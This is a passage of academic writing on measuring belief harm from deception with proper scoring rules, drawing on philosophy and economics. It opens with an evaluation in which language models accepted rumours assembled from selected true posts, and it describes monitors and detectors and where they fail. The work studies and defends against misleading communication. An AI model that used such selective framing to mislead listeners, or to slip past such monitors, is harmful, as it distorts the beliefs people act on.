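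Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65 percent of the time. Acceptance averaged 74.4 percent for proprietary models and 70.3 percent for open-weight models. Many were also confident. In 56 of the 84 model-event pairs, at least half the runs ended in acceptance after a first report with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more.

One feed about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* mentioned a police officer near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The model concluded, with 0.92 confidence, that he was the first victim, though the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. Another model took a count of 13 people at the Sydney café siege to be the number of hostages. In both cases the listener wrongly supplied a connection that nobody had stated, whereas Enke's participants forgot about missing evidence.

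Having several models read the same feed didn't fix the problem. A majority vote of five models accepted between 59.6 and 75.0 percent of the rumours, depending on the model group. Another model that could check the five reports against the original posts still accepted 57.7 to 69.5 percent. When readers make the same inference from the same selection of posts, their agreement isn't independent evidence.

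These acceptance rates don't measure belief harm. A rumour may turn out to be true, and a model that accepts a true rumour on weak grounds still ends up with a lower loss. To score the feeds, an evaluator would need to know whether each rumour was true and what each model believed before reading.

Hu and colleagues measured changes in belief in a smaller set of 223 misleading feeds, using six models. For each model, they found the post that raised belief in the rumour most when read alone. Deleting that post from the feed reversed a verdict of "true" in 15.5 percent of the feeds, compared with 4.8 percent when they deleted another post at random. Adding it to ordinary coverage of the same event had almost no effect on average. The false impression came largely from the combination of posts, so grading them one at a time would miss much of it. Order may matter too. In *Using Cognitive Models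 to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the evidence from historical criminal trials in an order favouring either the prosecution or the defence. The order still had some effect on the models.

Hu and colleagues then built artificial worlds in which they could check every fact, and wrote feeds that did establish their claims. Three models correctly accepted these claims at least 96 percent of the time. But their responses to individual posts followed much the same pattern as for the misleading feeds. A detector that flagged feeds whose posts differed unusually in their effects would have flagged between 81 and 100 percent of the sound ones. How strongly or unevenly a message moves a listener doesn't reveal whether it misleads, so calculating a belief score requires knowing the truth, or at least the full evidence.

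When the truth isn't known, one can check whether the posts support the conclusion. Hu and colleagues tried a monitor that warns the model when a feed pushes a claim but contains no single post that would establish it. The warning made four models' decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. The monitor found such a post in 6.3 percent of the rumour feeds and only 38.8 percent of the non-rumour feeds, partly because it never combines evidence from several posts. A reader that followed it strictly would be harder to fool with selected true posts, but would also refuse to accept many conclusions that the posts support together.

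## Which loss function should be used?

A loss function for deception should be proper, because an improper one can credit a speaker for exaggerating. But infinitely many losses are proper, and a true statement sometimes counts as harmful under one but not another. Choosing among them largely means deciding what the listener needs the beliefs for.

### Losses that reward exaggeration

Plain distance from the truth, which rewards a seller for talking a buyer into certainty, belongs to a family of losses that raise the distance to some power $k$. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 that a basement is dry, then for $k>1$ the credence with the lowest expected loss satisfies

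$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/(k-1)}$$

| Power | Credence with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain distance) | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 |
| 2 (Brier) | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 |

With a power of 3, a seller would get credit for making the buyer doubt good evidence.

Small changes to a proper loss can make it improper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, points out that this happens when we take the square root of the Brier sum, which gives ordinary straight-line distance. Someone with a credence of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.25 under it, and could cut that to 0.14 by claiming certainty. Levinstein also imagines drawing a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. If the loss is instead the sum of the absolute differences between each credence and the truth, a person who gives each colour a credence of 1/3 has a loss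 of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives every colour a credence of 0 has a loss of only 1, despite being sure that the ball will be none of the three colours.

These problems don't appear in a single conversation about a yes-or-no question if the evaluator knows the answer. A credence closer to the truth then has a lower loss under every rule mentioned so far, so the rules agree on whether the message did harm and differ only on how much. But evaluators average over conversations, and the rules can then disagree on whether there was harm at all. If seven basements in ten are dry and all ten buyers start with a credence of 0.7 that theirs is dry, a seller who makes them all certain of it reduces their average distance from the truth from 0.42 to 0.30 but raises their average Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.30. Belief misalignment, a published measure that uses plain distance, would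 therefore count the seller as improving the buyers' beliefs on average, even when the evaluator knows every answer.

The size of the loss also matters when we compare conversations. Suppose two basements are wet. One seller moves a buyer's credence in "dry" from 0.6 to 0.8, and another moves a buyer from 0.9 to 0.99. Under the Brier loss the first seller does more harm (0.28 against 0.17), but under the log loss the second does more than three times as much (2.30 against 0.69).

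### Does accuracy require a proper loss?

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that someone who values only accuracy has no reason to insist on proper losses. They compare grading beliefs with grading exams. A teacher who gives no marks for a wrong answer or a blank encourages guessing. One who deducts marks for wrong answers discourages guessing, and that may be better for training doctors. Both teachers reward accuracy, but they also reward different attitudes to risk.

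Losses that raise the error to the power of 1.5 or 3 give the best possible score to someone who is certain of every truth, and a better score whenever a credence moves towards the truth. The usual reason for excluding them is that a rational person shouldn't expect some other credence to be more accurate than their own. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that excluding them for this reason shows we value coherence or self-trust as well as accuracy.

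Daoust and Côté-Bouchard also appeal to an example with three true claims. One weather channel gives the claims credences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. They would rather watch the second channel, although the first has the lower total Brier loss (0.77 against 0.81). This seems to be an objection to the Brier loss rather than to proper rules in general, because the spherical loss, which is also proper, is lower for the second channel (0.89 against 0.91).

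Douven defends improper losses on different grounds. If a television network grades applicants for a forecasting job without telling them the rule, they have no reason to misstate their credences, so the network can use any rule it likes. Keeping the rule secret deals with dishonest forecasters but not with the seller's exaggeration, because an average based on plain distance gives the seller credit even if nobody in the conversation has heard of the score.

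So accuracy alone may not require a proper loss. But a score for speakers also shouldn't treat a speaker as helping when they move a listener away from what the evidence supports, and that does require a proper loss.

### A true statement that raises the Brier loss

With three or more possibilities, proper losses can disagree about a single message even when the evaluator knows the truth. In *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, Lewis and Fallis imagine a murder that Tom, Dick or Harry must have committed. Tom did it, but the detective's credences are 1/7 for Tom and 3/7 each for Dick and Harry. Suppose a witness truthfully says that it wasn't Harry, which doesn't help distinguish between Tom and Dick. The detective's credences become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry.

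| Loss, with Tom guilty | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.102 | 1.125 |
| Log | 1.946 | 1.386 |
| Spherical | 0.771 | 0.684 |

(With several states, the spherical loss is one minus the credence in the truth divided by the square root of the sum of the squared credences.)

The same two philosophers had used a similar example against the Brier loss in 2016. They think that ruling out a false hypothesis while learning nothing else must count as progress, since much of science works this way. Lewis and Fallis also consider longer lists of suspects. If each innocent suspect is three times as likely as the culprit and $n$ innocent suspects remain, the Brier loss is

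$$\frac{9n(n+1)}{(3n+1)^2}$$

The loss starts at 1.03 with ten innocent suspects. It rises each time the detective clears one of them, reaching 1.125 when one innocent suspect is left, and drops to zero only when the detective clears that last one.

This happens only if the detective's initial credence in Tom is low. With two equally suspected innocents, clearing one raises the Brier loss only if that credence starts below about 15.5 percent. The detective can't expect the loss to rise, because a proper loss falls on average for someone who updates correctly, but it can rise when the unlikely suspect turns out to be guilty.

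Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, defends the Brier loss and argues that eliminating a falsehood can be misleading. In a version of Dunn's example, a house has a sound roof, sound wiring and a sound basement. A buyer gives 80 percent to only the roof being bad, 19 percent to only the roof being sound, and 1 percent to the combinations in which the roof and at least one other feature are sound. The buyer then learns that the roof is sound. This removes a false possibility, but the buyer's credences in sound wiring and a sound basement each fall from 0.81 to 0.03. Dunn calls this a bad trade, yet the log loss over the combinations improves, because the credence in the true combination rises from 0.003 to 0.017.

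Lewis and Fallis answer that the example mixes up accuracy and closeness to the truth. A buyer who is wrong only about the roof is nearly right, whereas Dick and Harry are equally wrong answers to the question of who killed the victim.

Dunn also argues that it is better to spread a mistaken belief over several falsehoods than to put it all on one. This reply does apply to the murder, because the detective now has a credence of 3/4 in a single innocent man. Lewis and Fallis accept that such concentration can be bad, but they don't think it should outweigh the elimination of a suspect. The witness's statement multiplied the credences in Tom and Dick by the same factor, 7/4, so it didn't favour Dick over Tom. By the same reasoning, they count it as progress when a detective moves from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0), although that detective is now almost certain that an innocent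 man did it.

Whether the statement favoured Dick depends on how we measure the change. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, suggests comparing differences rather than ratios. Tom's credence rose by 11 percentage points and Dick's by 32. Park shows that the Brier loss never rises if the truth gains at least as many points as every falsehood does. The proof is short. Write $b_i$ and $p_i$ for the credences before and after, and $d_i=p_i-b_i$ for the gains, with state $j$ true. The change in the Brier loss is

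$$\sum_i d_i(p_i+b_i)-2d_j$$

If no $d_i$ is larger than $d_j$, the sum is at most $d_j\sum_i(p_i+b_i)=2d_j$, so the change can't be positive.

Park also gives an example in which treating equal ratios as neutral seems doubtful. Someone draws a card, and a lottery takes place only if the card is a heart. You have a ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning if the lottery goes ahead. You learn that the card isn't black. In fact it is a heart and you will win. Your credence that you will win has doubled, but only from 1/400 to 1/200, while your credences in "heart, and I lose" and "diamond" have each risen by about 0.25. The log loss falls by 0.69, as it would if the credence had doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. The Brier loss rises from 1.37 to 1.49.

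We can split the Brier loss in the murder case by suspect. The witness's statement reduces the loss by 0.17 on whether Tom did it and by 0.18 on whether Harry did, but raises it by 0.38 on whether Dick did. A detective who is about to decide whether to arrest Dick is worse off for hearing the statement. But a detective who is dividing officers among the suspects in proportion to how likely she thinks each is to be guilty is better off, because more officers will now investigate Tom. We can't determine from the murder case alone which detective the score should represent.

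Switching to the log loss doesn't always avoid the problem. Evaluators often ask a listener about a list of yes-or-no claims and add up the losses. Say a detective has three suspects, and the first, Tom, is guilty. If the detective's credences in their guilt go from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), the sum of the log losses on the three claims rises from 3.80 to 3.89.

Lewis and Fallis prove that the same thing happens with any proper loss that is continuous, adds up over claims, and assigns equal loss to equal errors about true and false claims. Let $s(x)$ be the loss from giving credence $x$ to a false claim. Strict propriety requires that someone with credence 1/2 expect a lower loss from keeping that credence than from claiming certainty, so $s(\tfrac12)<\tfrac12[s(0)+s(1)]$. Two innocent suspects at 1/2 each therefore give a lower total loss than one at 1 and the other at 0. Clearing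 one of them moves the other to 1 when the credence in the culprit is zero, so the total loss rises. By continuity, it also rises when that credence is very small.

### Can axioms settle it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions that single out the Brier loss, and another that allows every additive, continuous, strictly proper loss. McCutcheon notes that many investigators are implicitly pluralists about which loss to use.

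One argument for the Brier loss, which Dunn attributes to Richard Pettigrew, is that it is symmetric. Each of these losses has a measure of the distance from one set of credences to another, and only the Brier loss's measure gives the same distance in both directions. Pettigrew thinks that if the direction mattered, we would have intuitions about which one was right. Dunn replies that a lack of such intuitions proves little, and that the direction might well matter because a belief and the truth are different kinds of thing.

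Kullback–Leibler divergence has a natural direction for speaker-expected harm, because the speaker's own credences supply the weights. If a seller has a credence of 0.3 that a basement is dry and a buyer has a credence of 0.8, the divergence is 0.58 when weighted by the seller's credences and 0.53 when weighted by the buyer's. Only the first figure measures the harm the seller expects to do to the buyer, so the asymmetry isn't a defect here.

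### Certainty in a falsehood

The log loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when a listener gives the truth a credence of 1 percent, 13.8 when the credence is one in a million, and infinite when it is zero. The two-state Brier loss for the same three credences is 0.98, just under 1, and 1.

If one listener in a thousand conversations ends up certain of something false, the average log loss is infinite, whatever happened in the other 999. How a listener rounds can also matter, since reporting a true claim's probability as 0 percent instead of 1 percent raises the loss from 4.6 to infinity. Douven mentions that the economist Reinhard Selten preferred the Brier loss partly because the log loss is too sensitive to small differences in some situations and not sensitive enough in others.

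One reason for the unlimited penalty is that Bayes' rule multiplies the credence a listener already has, so a listener who gives the truth a credence of exactly zero can never recover, however much evidence arrives. At one in a million, recovery is possible but takes strong evidence. The log loss is a rough measure of how much evidence the listener needs to recover, which is useful if they will go on learning.

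Differences between credences stop affecting a listener's actions once the credences are close enough to 0 or 1. In Levinstein's example, someone with a credence of 0.01 that their house will burn down next year will pay a good deal for insurance, while someone at 0.0001 won't. But credences of one in a million and one in ten million lead to the same behaviour. An evaluator can allow for this by treating every credence below 1 percent as 1 percent, and every credence above 99 percent as 99 percent, before computing the log loss of a yes-or-no claim. This caps the loss at 4.6. The score is still proper, but not strictly proper, because it treats all credences beyond the same limit alike.

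### Choosing a loss by choosing decisions

Levinstein uses a theorem that M. J. Schervish published in 1989 to explain why losses should be proper and how to choose among the proper ones. Wu's result is that every proper score is the payoff in some decision problem. Schervish's theorem shows which decisions a given loss corresponds to.

Suppose a buyer gains 3 by buying a house with a dry basement and loses 7 by buying one with a wet basement. Buying is worthwhile if the buyer's credence in "dry" is above 0.7. Compared with the best choice, passing up a dry house means a loss of 3, and buying a wet one means a loss of 7. Dividing by the total stakes of 10 gives losses of 0.3 and 0.7. In general, for a decision with a cutoff of $t$, the loss is $1-t$ times the stakes for wrongly declining to act and $t$ times the stakes for wrongly acting.

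The buyer may not know the cutoff in advance, because it depends on the asking price. Let $m(t)$ be the probability density of facing a cutoff of $t$, multiplied by the expected stakes. The expected loss from acting on a credence of $p$ is then

$$\text{if dry: }\int_p^1(1-t)\,m(t)\,dt\qquad\text{if wet: }\int_0^p t\,m(t)\,dt$$

If the basement is dry, the buyer wrongly turns down every deal with a cutoff above $p$. If it is wet, the buyer wrongly accepts every deal with a cutoff below $p$. Any loss of this form is proper, and it is strictly proper if $m$ is positive almost everywhere. Apart from uninteresting exceptions, every proper loss for a yes-or-no claim has this form.

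The familiar losses therefore correspond to different expectations about what the listener will have to decide:

| Loss | $m(t)$ | At cutoff 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | $2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log | $1/[t(1-t)]$ | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | $(2t^2-2t+1)^{-3/2}$ | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The Brier loss suits someone who will face a bet at a random price. The log loss suits decisions about rare disasters, such as whether to buy insurance, at least until the probabilities become negligible. Levinstein recommends something like the spherical loss for a forecast of rain, because people usually cancel a picnic or take an umbrella when they think the chance of rain is above about 50%.

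This gives belief harm a concrete meaning. When a seller's remark raises a buyer's credence from 0.6 to 0.8 and the basement is wet, the buyer becomes willing to accept bad deals with cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.8. Adding up the cost of those deals gives

$$\int_{0.6}^{0.8}2t\,dt=0.28\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_{0.6}^{0.8}\frac{dt}{1-t}=0.69$$

which are the Brier and log harms. If we know that this buyer's only decision has a cutoff of 0.7 and stakes of 10, the remark costs 7. A remark that moves the same buyer from 0.8 to 0.9 costs nothing.

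The problem with plain distance, by the same theorem, is that no mixture of decisions produces it. Its slope would require $m(p)=1/(1-p)$ for a dry basement and $m(p)=1/p$ for a wet one, and these are equal only at $p=0.5$.

Even with two states, the expected decisions can change which reporting policy is better. Levinstein considers a baseball fan whose credence in a win is 0.5 and compares two ways of learning about the game. The fan can learn who is pitching, which moves the credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20 percent chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. The expected Brier loss is lower for learning about the pitcher (0.1875 against 0.2), but the expected log loss is lower for the chance of learning the result (0.55 against 0.56). The first option is like a speaker who gives everybody a hint, and the second is like one who tells a fifth of the audience the whole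 truth. The log loss rewards certainty more because it puts so much weight on decisions that require it.

Other comparisons give the same result under every strictly proper loss. Suppose two listeners start at 0.5 and update correctly by Bayes' rule. If one ends up at 0.8 or 0.2 and the other at 0.6 or 0.4, the first is better informed for any decision they might face.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think this practical argument for propriety has gaps. A very ill woman may take comfort in falsely believing that she will recover, and that belief may be good for her however inaccurate it is. Levinstein explicitly excludes such cases by assuming that beliefs have no direct value. Some truths also have no practical use. If you know you have ten seconds to live, the number of giant sequoias in Muir Woods won't affect anything you do. Then $m$ is zero at every cutoff, so every credence has the same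 loss.

Levinstein's argument needs only a remote possibility that the belief will matter, so ordinary trivia doesn't defeat it. But grounding the score in decisions has a limit, since lying to the dying person about the sequoias would then do no belief harm. Someone who still thinks the lie is wrong must object to the lie itself, or value true beliefs for their own sake.

### How much can we say without knowing the decisions?

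An evaluator may know little about what listeners will do with their beliefs. In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) works out which beliefs we can still call worse. He fixes the true state and considers a family of possible preferences. One belief is more damaging than another for that family if it never leads to a better payoff under any of those preferences and sometimes leads to a worse one. Sobel then matches each family with a way of ordering beliefs from less to more deceptive.

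| Ordering | When the new belief is more deceptive | Matching preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | It has moved directly away from the truth | All preferences |
| Proportional | The odds on the truth have fallen against some states and risen against none | One correct action for each state |
| Kullback–Leibler | The credence in the truth has fallen | Logarithmic |
| Binary-action | The credence that an offer is acceptable has moved the wrong way | Accept or reject |

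The proportional ordering uses the same mixture condition as Sobel's definition of a deceptive message. The Kullback–Leibler ordering ranks beliefs the same way the log loss does. Its listener is like the detective dividing officers among suspects. The listener divides a budget among the possible states, and their score is the logarithm of the share they placed on the true one.

For strong deception, the old belief $b$ must lie on the straight line between the new belief $p$ and complete certainty in the truth, $e$:

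$$b=\lambda p+(1-\lambda)e,\qquad 0\le\lambda<1$$

Every proper loss agrees that such a move does no good. As before, write $L(x,y)$ for the expected loss from stating $x$ when one's credences are $y$. Propriety gives $L(b,b)\le L(p,b)$. Because expected loss is a weighted average over states, we can split both sides using the formula for $b$ and rearrange:

$$(1-\lambda)\,[L(b,e)-L(p,e)]\le\lambda\,[L(p,p)-L(b,p)]\le 0$$

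The last step uses propriety again, this time for someone who holds $p$. So the loss when the truth comes out is at least as high after the message as before it.

The statement that Harry is innocent shows how the orderings differ. It moves the detective neither directly towards the truth nor directly away from it, so the strong ordering can't compare the detective's beliefs before and after. The statement helps on the proportional ordering, because Tom's odds rise against Harry and stay the same against Dick. It also helps on the Kullback–Leibler ordering. On the binary-action ordering, it helps with the decision whether to charge Harry but harms the decision whether to charge Dick, because the credence that Dick is guilty has risen from 3/7 to 3/4.

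An ordering that covers more listeners' preferences has to leave more pairs of beliefs unranked. Strong deception covers every listener, but with three states it ranks two beliefs only if they lie on the same line through the truth. The Kullback–Leibler ordering ranks any two beliefs that give the truth different credences, but it covers a much narrower family of listeners. A loss function ranks every pair by giving each belief a number, so it can't be right for every listener.

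Sobel suggests that regulators choose a definition to suit the purchase. The binary-action ordering fits a consumer deciding whether to buy something, and the proportional ordering fits one deciding which product to buy. For decisions about how much to buy, he has another ordering, under which a message is deceptive if it exaggerates and a milder exaggeration was available. In one of his examples, the harm is that consumers buy too much cereal. Kellogg cited a study to claim that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20 percent more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, but the US Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was misleading because half the children showed no increase.

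An evaluator of AI systems could take a similar approach. If a belief has moved directly away from the truth, the evaluator can report harm without knowing anything about the listener's plans. Otherwise, it makes sense to compute the change in more than one proper loss. If one rises and another falls, the evaluator should say which decisions the verdict depends on.

### Which claims count, and for how much?

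Suppose a seller makes the remark about the dry summer and also tells the buyer ten true facts about the paint and the door handles. If each fact takes the buyer from 0.5 to certainty, it reduces the Brier loss by 0.25. The ten facts together reduce the loss by 2.5, while the remark adds 0.28 for the wet basement. With equal weights, the seller counts as very helpful. The conversation counts as harmful only if the basement has more than about nine times the weight of each trivial fact.

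Requiring a loss to be strictly proper doesn't help in choosing these weights. Lewis and Fallis describe a strictly proper Brier loss that gives full weight to whether squirrels eat nuts and a millionth of that weight to every other claim. They think it is hopeless as a measure of accuracy, but someone who expected to make important decisions about squirrels might find it reasonable. On Levinstein's view, a claim's weight should reflect how likely the listener is to act on it and how much would be at stake. A claim about tomorrow's rain would then count for much more than one about the number of grains of sand in the Sahara.

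Dunn also lets interests set the weights, and shows that they can determine whether the same evidence counts as a gain or a loss in accuracy. Suppose it will be both rainy and windy this evening. A forecaster gives that combination a credence of 0.1 and each of the other three 0.3, then rules out there being neither rain nor wind. On whether it will rain, and on whether it will be windy, the forecaster's credence in the truth rises from 0.4 to 0.57. But on whether rain and wind will go together, it falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Under both the Brier and the log loss, the forecaster improves on the first two questions and gets worse on the third.

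Scoring every claim we can build from "rain" and "wind" doesn't avoid the choice. Dunn reports an argument by Graham Oddie that a full list of logical combinations gives the same score to someone who is half right and someone who is completely wrong. If it is rainy and windy, a person who believes "rain but no wind" is right about rain. A person who believes "no rain and no wind" is wrong about both, but right that there is either both or neither. Both people are right about the same number of claims on the full list. To say that the first person is closer to the truth, we have to give more weight to the plain questions about rain and wind.

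When the states have a natural order, an evaluator can choose claims that reflect it. Suppose a basement could be dry, damp or flooded, and is in fact flooded. We can borrow the credences from Douven's example of three colleagues. All three listeners give the truth 0.4:

| Credence in dry, damp, flooded | Brier | Log | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.185 |
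| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.225 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.305 |

The Brier and log losses therefore score the listener who leans towards "damp" the same as the one who leans towards "dry". The ranked probability score gives them different losses, and it is proper. It averages the two-state Brier losses on two claims, "the basement is dry" and "the basement is dry or damp", so it is the Brier loss with a different list of claims.

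Douven proves that the Brier loss becomes improper if each false state is weighted by its distance from the truth, so that worse mistakes count for more. Under this rule, one of the colleagues in the example would keep finding that other credences had a lower expected loss than his own. If he kept switching to them, he would settle at (0.083, 0.833, 0.083) after 442 steps. His two colleagues would reach the same credences from different starting points, although none of them had learned anything.

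The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no claim. Because buying a wet house costs 7 and missing a dry one costs 3, an evaluator might multiply the Brier loss by 7 when the basement is wet and by 3 when it is dry. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 that the basement is dry, the buyer would have the lowest expected loss at 0.3, so a seller who frightened the buyer into moving from 0.5 to 0.3 would get credit for it. It is safer to reflect these costs by putting more weight on cutoffs near 0.7, where this buyer's decision changes. By Schervish's theorem, the loss then stays proper.

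## What if the listener does not update by Bayes' rule?

An honest speaker can get a bad score because the listener reasons badly, whichever loss the evaluator picks. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test for it is positive for 90 percent of ill people and 9 percent of well people. A doctor tests 10,000 patients and truthfully tells each one the result. Of the 981 who test positive, only 90 are ill, so a patient who tests positive should have a credence of 0.092 in being ill.

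Now suppose the patients ignore how rare the disease is. They know that an ill person is ten times as likely to test positive as a well one, and they use that ratio as their odds:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.09}=0.909$$

By the same reasoning, a negative result raises a patient's estimate of the chance that they are ill from 0.01 to 0.099, about ten times what it was before the test. Patients' average Brier loss rises from 0.0099 to 0.083, and their average log loss from 0.056 to 0.311. The doctor does harm by both measures, despite telling every patient the truth and hiding no results.

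It gets worse if we look only at the patients who test positive. These are the average Brier losses for different things the doctor could say to them, assuming they believe what they hear:

| What the doctor says after a positive result | Patient who ignores the base rate | Correct Bayesian patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| "Positive" | 0.751 | 0.083 |
| "Negative" | 0.083 | 0.092 |

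The lie scores far better than the truth for the patient who ignores the base rate, because it happens to leave the patient's belief at 0.099, close to the correct 0.092.

We could also score the patient's belief about whether the test was positive. If the two claims have equal weight, the truthful report lowers the total loss by 0.15 and the lie raises it by 0.18. But the patient will decide about treatment based on whether they think they are ill, and the truth scores better only if the claim about the test gets at least two-thirds as much weight as the claim about the illness. The lie about the dragon raised the same problem.

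The doctor could also give a better true message, such as "Your test was positive, and about one in eleven people with a positive result has the disease." If the patient accepts this figure, their loss is 0.08333, slightly less than the 0.08338 for the lie. The lie therefore scores better only when the doctor has no explanation that the patient will accept.

### Models of biased updating

The economist David Grether proposed a rule in 1980 that puts separate weights on the prior and the evidence. In the form that Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, gives it, the listener's credence in state $s$ after message $m$ is

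$$r_m(s)=\frac{\pi(s)^{\alpha}\,\sigma(m\mid s)^{\beta}}{\sum_t \pi(t)^{\alpha}\,\sigma(m\mid t)^{\beta}}$$

where $\pi$ is the prior and $\sigma$ the reporting policy. Bayes' rule has $\alpha=\beta=1$. A listener with $\alpha$ below 1 gives the prior too little weight, and the patients above are the extreme case of $\alpha=0$. A listener with $\beta$ below 1 underreacts to evidence, and one with $\beta$ above 1 overreacts.

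Another common model is linear underreaction, in which the listener moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. Both models belong to a class that Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang introduced in 2022 and called systematic distortions. The listener behaves as if they first worked out the Bayesian posterior $p_m$ and then bent it by a fixed rule that may depend on the prior:

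$$r_m=D_\pi(p_m)$$

A speaker sending a single message can still find the best policy by Kamenica and Gentzkow's method of drawing a concave curve over the payoffs. The only change is that the payoff at each Bayesian posterior now comes from the action the listener takes at the distorted posterior.

With the disease test, these models give:

| Listener | Credence after a positive | Credence after a negative | Average Brier loss |
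|---|---|---|---|
| Hears nothing | | | 0.0099 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.092 | 0.001 | 0.0092 |
| Ignores the prior ($\alpha=0$) | 0.909 | 0.099 | 0.0834 |
| Underweights the prior ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.501 | 0.011 | 0.0257 |
| Overreacts to evidence ($\beta=2$) | 0.503 | 0.0001 | 0.0257 |
| Underreacts to evidence ($\beta=0.5$) | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.0095 |
| Moves halfway to the Bayesian posterior | 0.051 | 0.006 | 0.0094 |

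Honest test results harm the listeners who underweight the prior or overreact, but help the ones who underreact.

Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, covers more kinds of mistake. A "biased decoder" may have the wrong prior, misunderstand the speaker's reporting policy or break Bayes' rule. Braghieri splits the value of a message to such a listener into three parts. In terms of belief harm, with $b$ for the listener's own prior, the split is

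$$\text{harm}=-\Big[G(\pi)-\sum_m P(m)\,G(p_m)\Big]-d(\pi,b)+\sum_m P(m)\,d(p_m,r_m)$$

The bracketed term is a correct Bayesian's gain from the messages. The function $d(q,r)$ is the extra loss from holding credence $r$ when $q$ is right, which for the two-state Brier loss is $(q-r)^2$. So the second term is the loss from the listener's initial error, and the last term is the average loss from misreading the messages. For the patients who ignore the base rate, the harm is $-0.0007-0+0.0742=0.0735$, and misreading is by far the largest term.

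Braghieri's split avoids a weakness of the split between calibration and refinement, in which opposite errors can cancel if different messages leave the listener with the same credence. Braghieri's terms group cases by message, so those errors add up. But an evaluator needs to know how often each state holds when each message is sent.

The initial error matters because a badly mistaken listener can gain more from honest speech than one with accurate beliefs. In Braghieri's example, the right-hand gate of a German car park is the entrance 80 percent of the time, but a British driver thinks it is the entrance only 20 percent of the time. Without signs, the British driver picks the left-hand gate and is correct 20 percent of the time. If the driver can read the signs *Einfahrt* (entrance) and *Ausfahrt* (exit), that rises to 100 percent. A driver with the correct prior gains only 20 percentage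 points, from 80 percent to 100. But if the British driver thinks *Ausfahrt* means entrance, the chance of choosing the correct gate falls from 20 percent to zero, although both signs are accurate.

Braghieri calls it a misunderstanding when the speaker wrongly expects the listener to read the messages correctly, and deception when the speaker knowingly and successfully sends a message that lowers the listener's credence in the true state. Speaker-expected harm separates the two cases in a similar way. A doctor who assumes that patients allow for the base rate expects a positive report to reduce their loss by 0.007, while a doctor who knows that they ignore it expects the same report to raise their loss by 0.66.

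### When listening is still safe

The proof that a correct Bayesian can't lose on average also works for some biased listeners. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study people who give algorithmic advice too little weight, such as merchants who partly discount a marketplace's fraud warnings. Their listener moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the Bayesian posterior:

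$$r_m=\lambda p_m+(1-\lambda)\pi$$

Pan and colleagues prove that no reporting policy leaves this listener's decisions worse on average than hearing nothing. The same holds for beliefs under any proper loss. Expected loss is a weighted average over states, so $L(r_m,r_m)=\lambda L(r_m,p_m)+(1-\lambda)L(r_m,\pi)$. Rearranging this and using propriety twice gives

$$\lambda L(r_m,p_m)=L(r_m,r_m)-(1-\lambda)L(r_m,\pi)\le L(\pi,r_m)-(1-\lambda)L(\pi,\pi)=\lambda L(\pi,p_m)$$

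So after every message, the listener's expected loss is no higher than if they had kept their prior.

This guarantee doesn't hold for overreaction. Braghieri shows that if a listener's posteriors are more extreme than the correct ones, the messages always make some decision worse. This can happen even when the Brier loss falls. A patient with $\beta=1.2$ moves to a credence of 0.138 after a positive test, and their average Brier loss drops from 0.0099 to 0.0094. But if treatment is worthwhile only above a credence of 0.12, this patient will wrongly choose it after every positive result. In this example, the average Brier loss rises above its starting point only when $\beta$ exceeds about 1.33.

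A speaker who knows the listener's bias can design messages around it, which can help or hurt the listener. Pan and colleagues describe a listener who moves only a fifth of the way to the Bayesian posterior. A speaker who takes her for a Bayesian sends evidence too weak to change what she does, so she gains nothing. A speaker who knows about her bias has to send stronger evidence, which raises her average payoff to 1/3. If she moves a third of the way instead, her average payoff is lower with the speaker who knows about her bias (0.25) than with the one who takes her for a Bayesian (0.30).

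### A wrong idea of how two issues connect

A listener can follow Bayes' rule, know the speaker's reporting policy and still end up worse off by listening, because their prior is wrong. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, imagine a company that cares only whether a project will be profitable. It hires a consultant who cares only whether the project is sustainable. The consultant commits to a policy for recommending that the company continue or terminate the project. The company knows that 65 percent of such projects are sustainable and 40 percent are profitable, but wrongly assumes that sustainability and profitability are unrelated.

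The second column below gives Senkov and Kerman's figures. The third is a variation with the same totals but a different connection between the two issues.

| Project | True share, their example | True share, variation | What the company assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable and profitable | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Sustainable and loss-making | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Unsustainable and profitable | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
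| Unsustainable and loss-making | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

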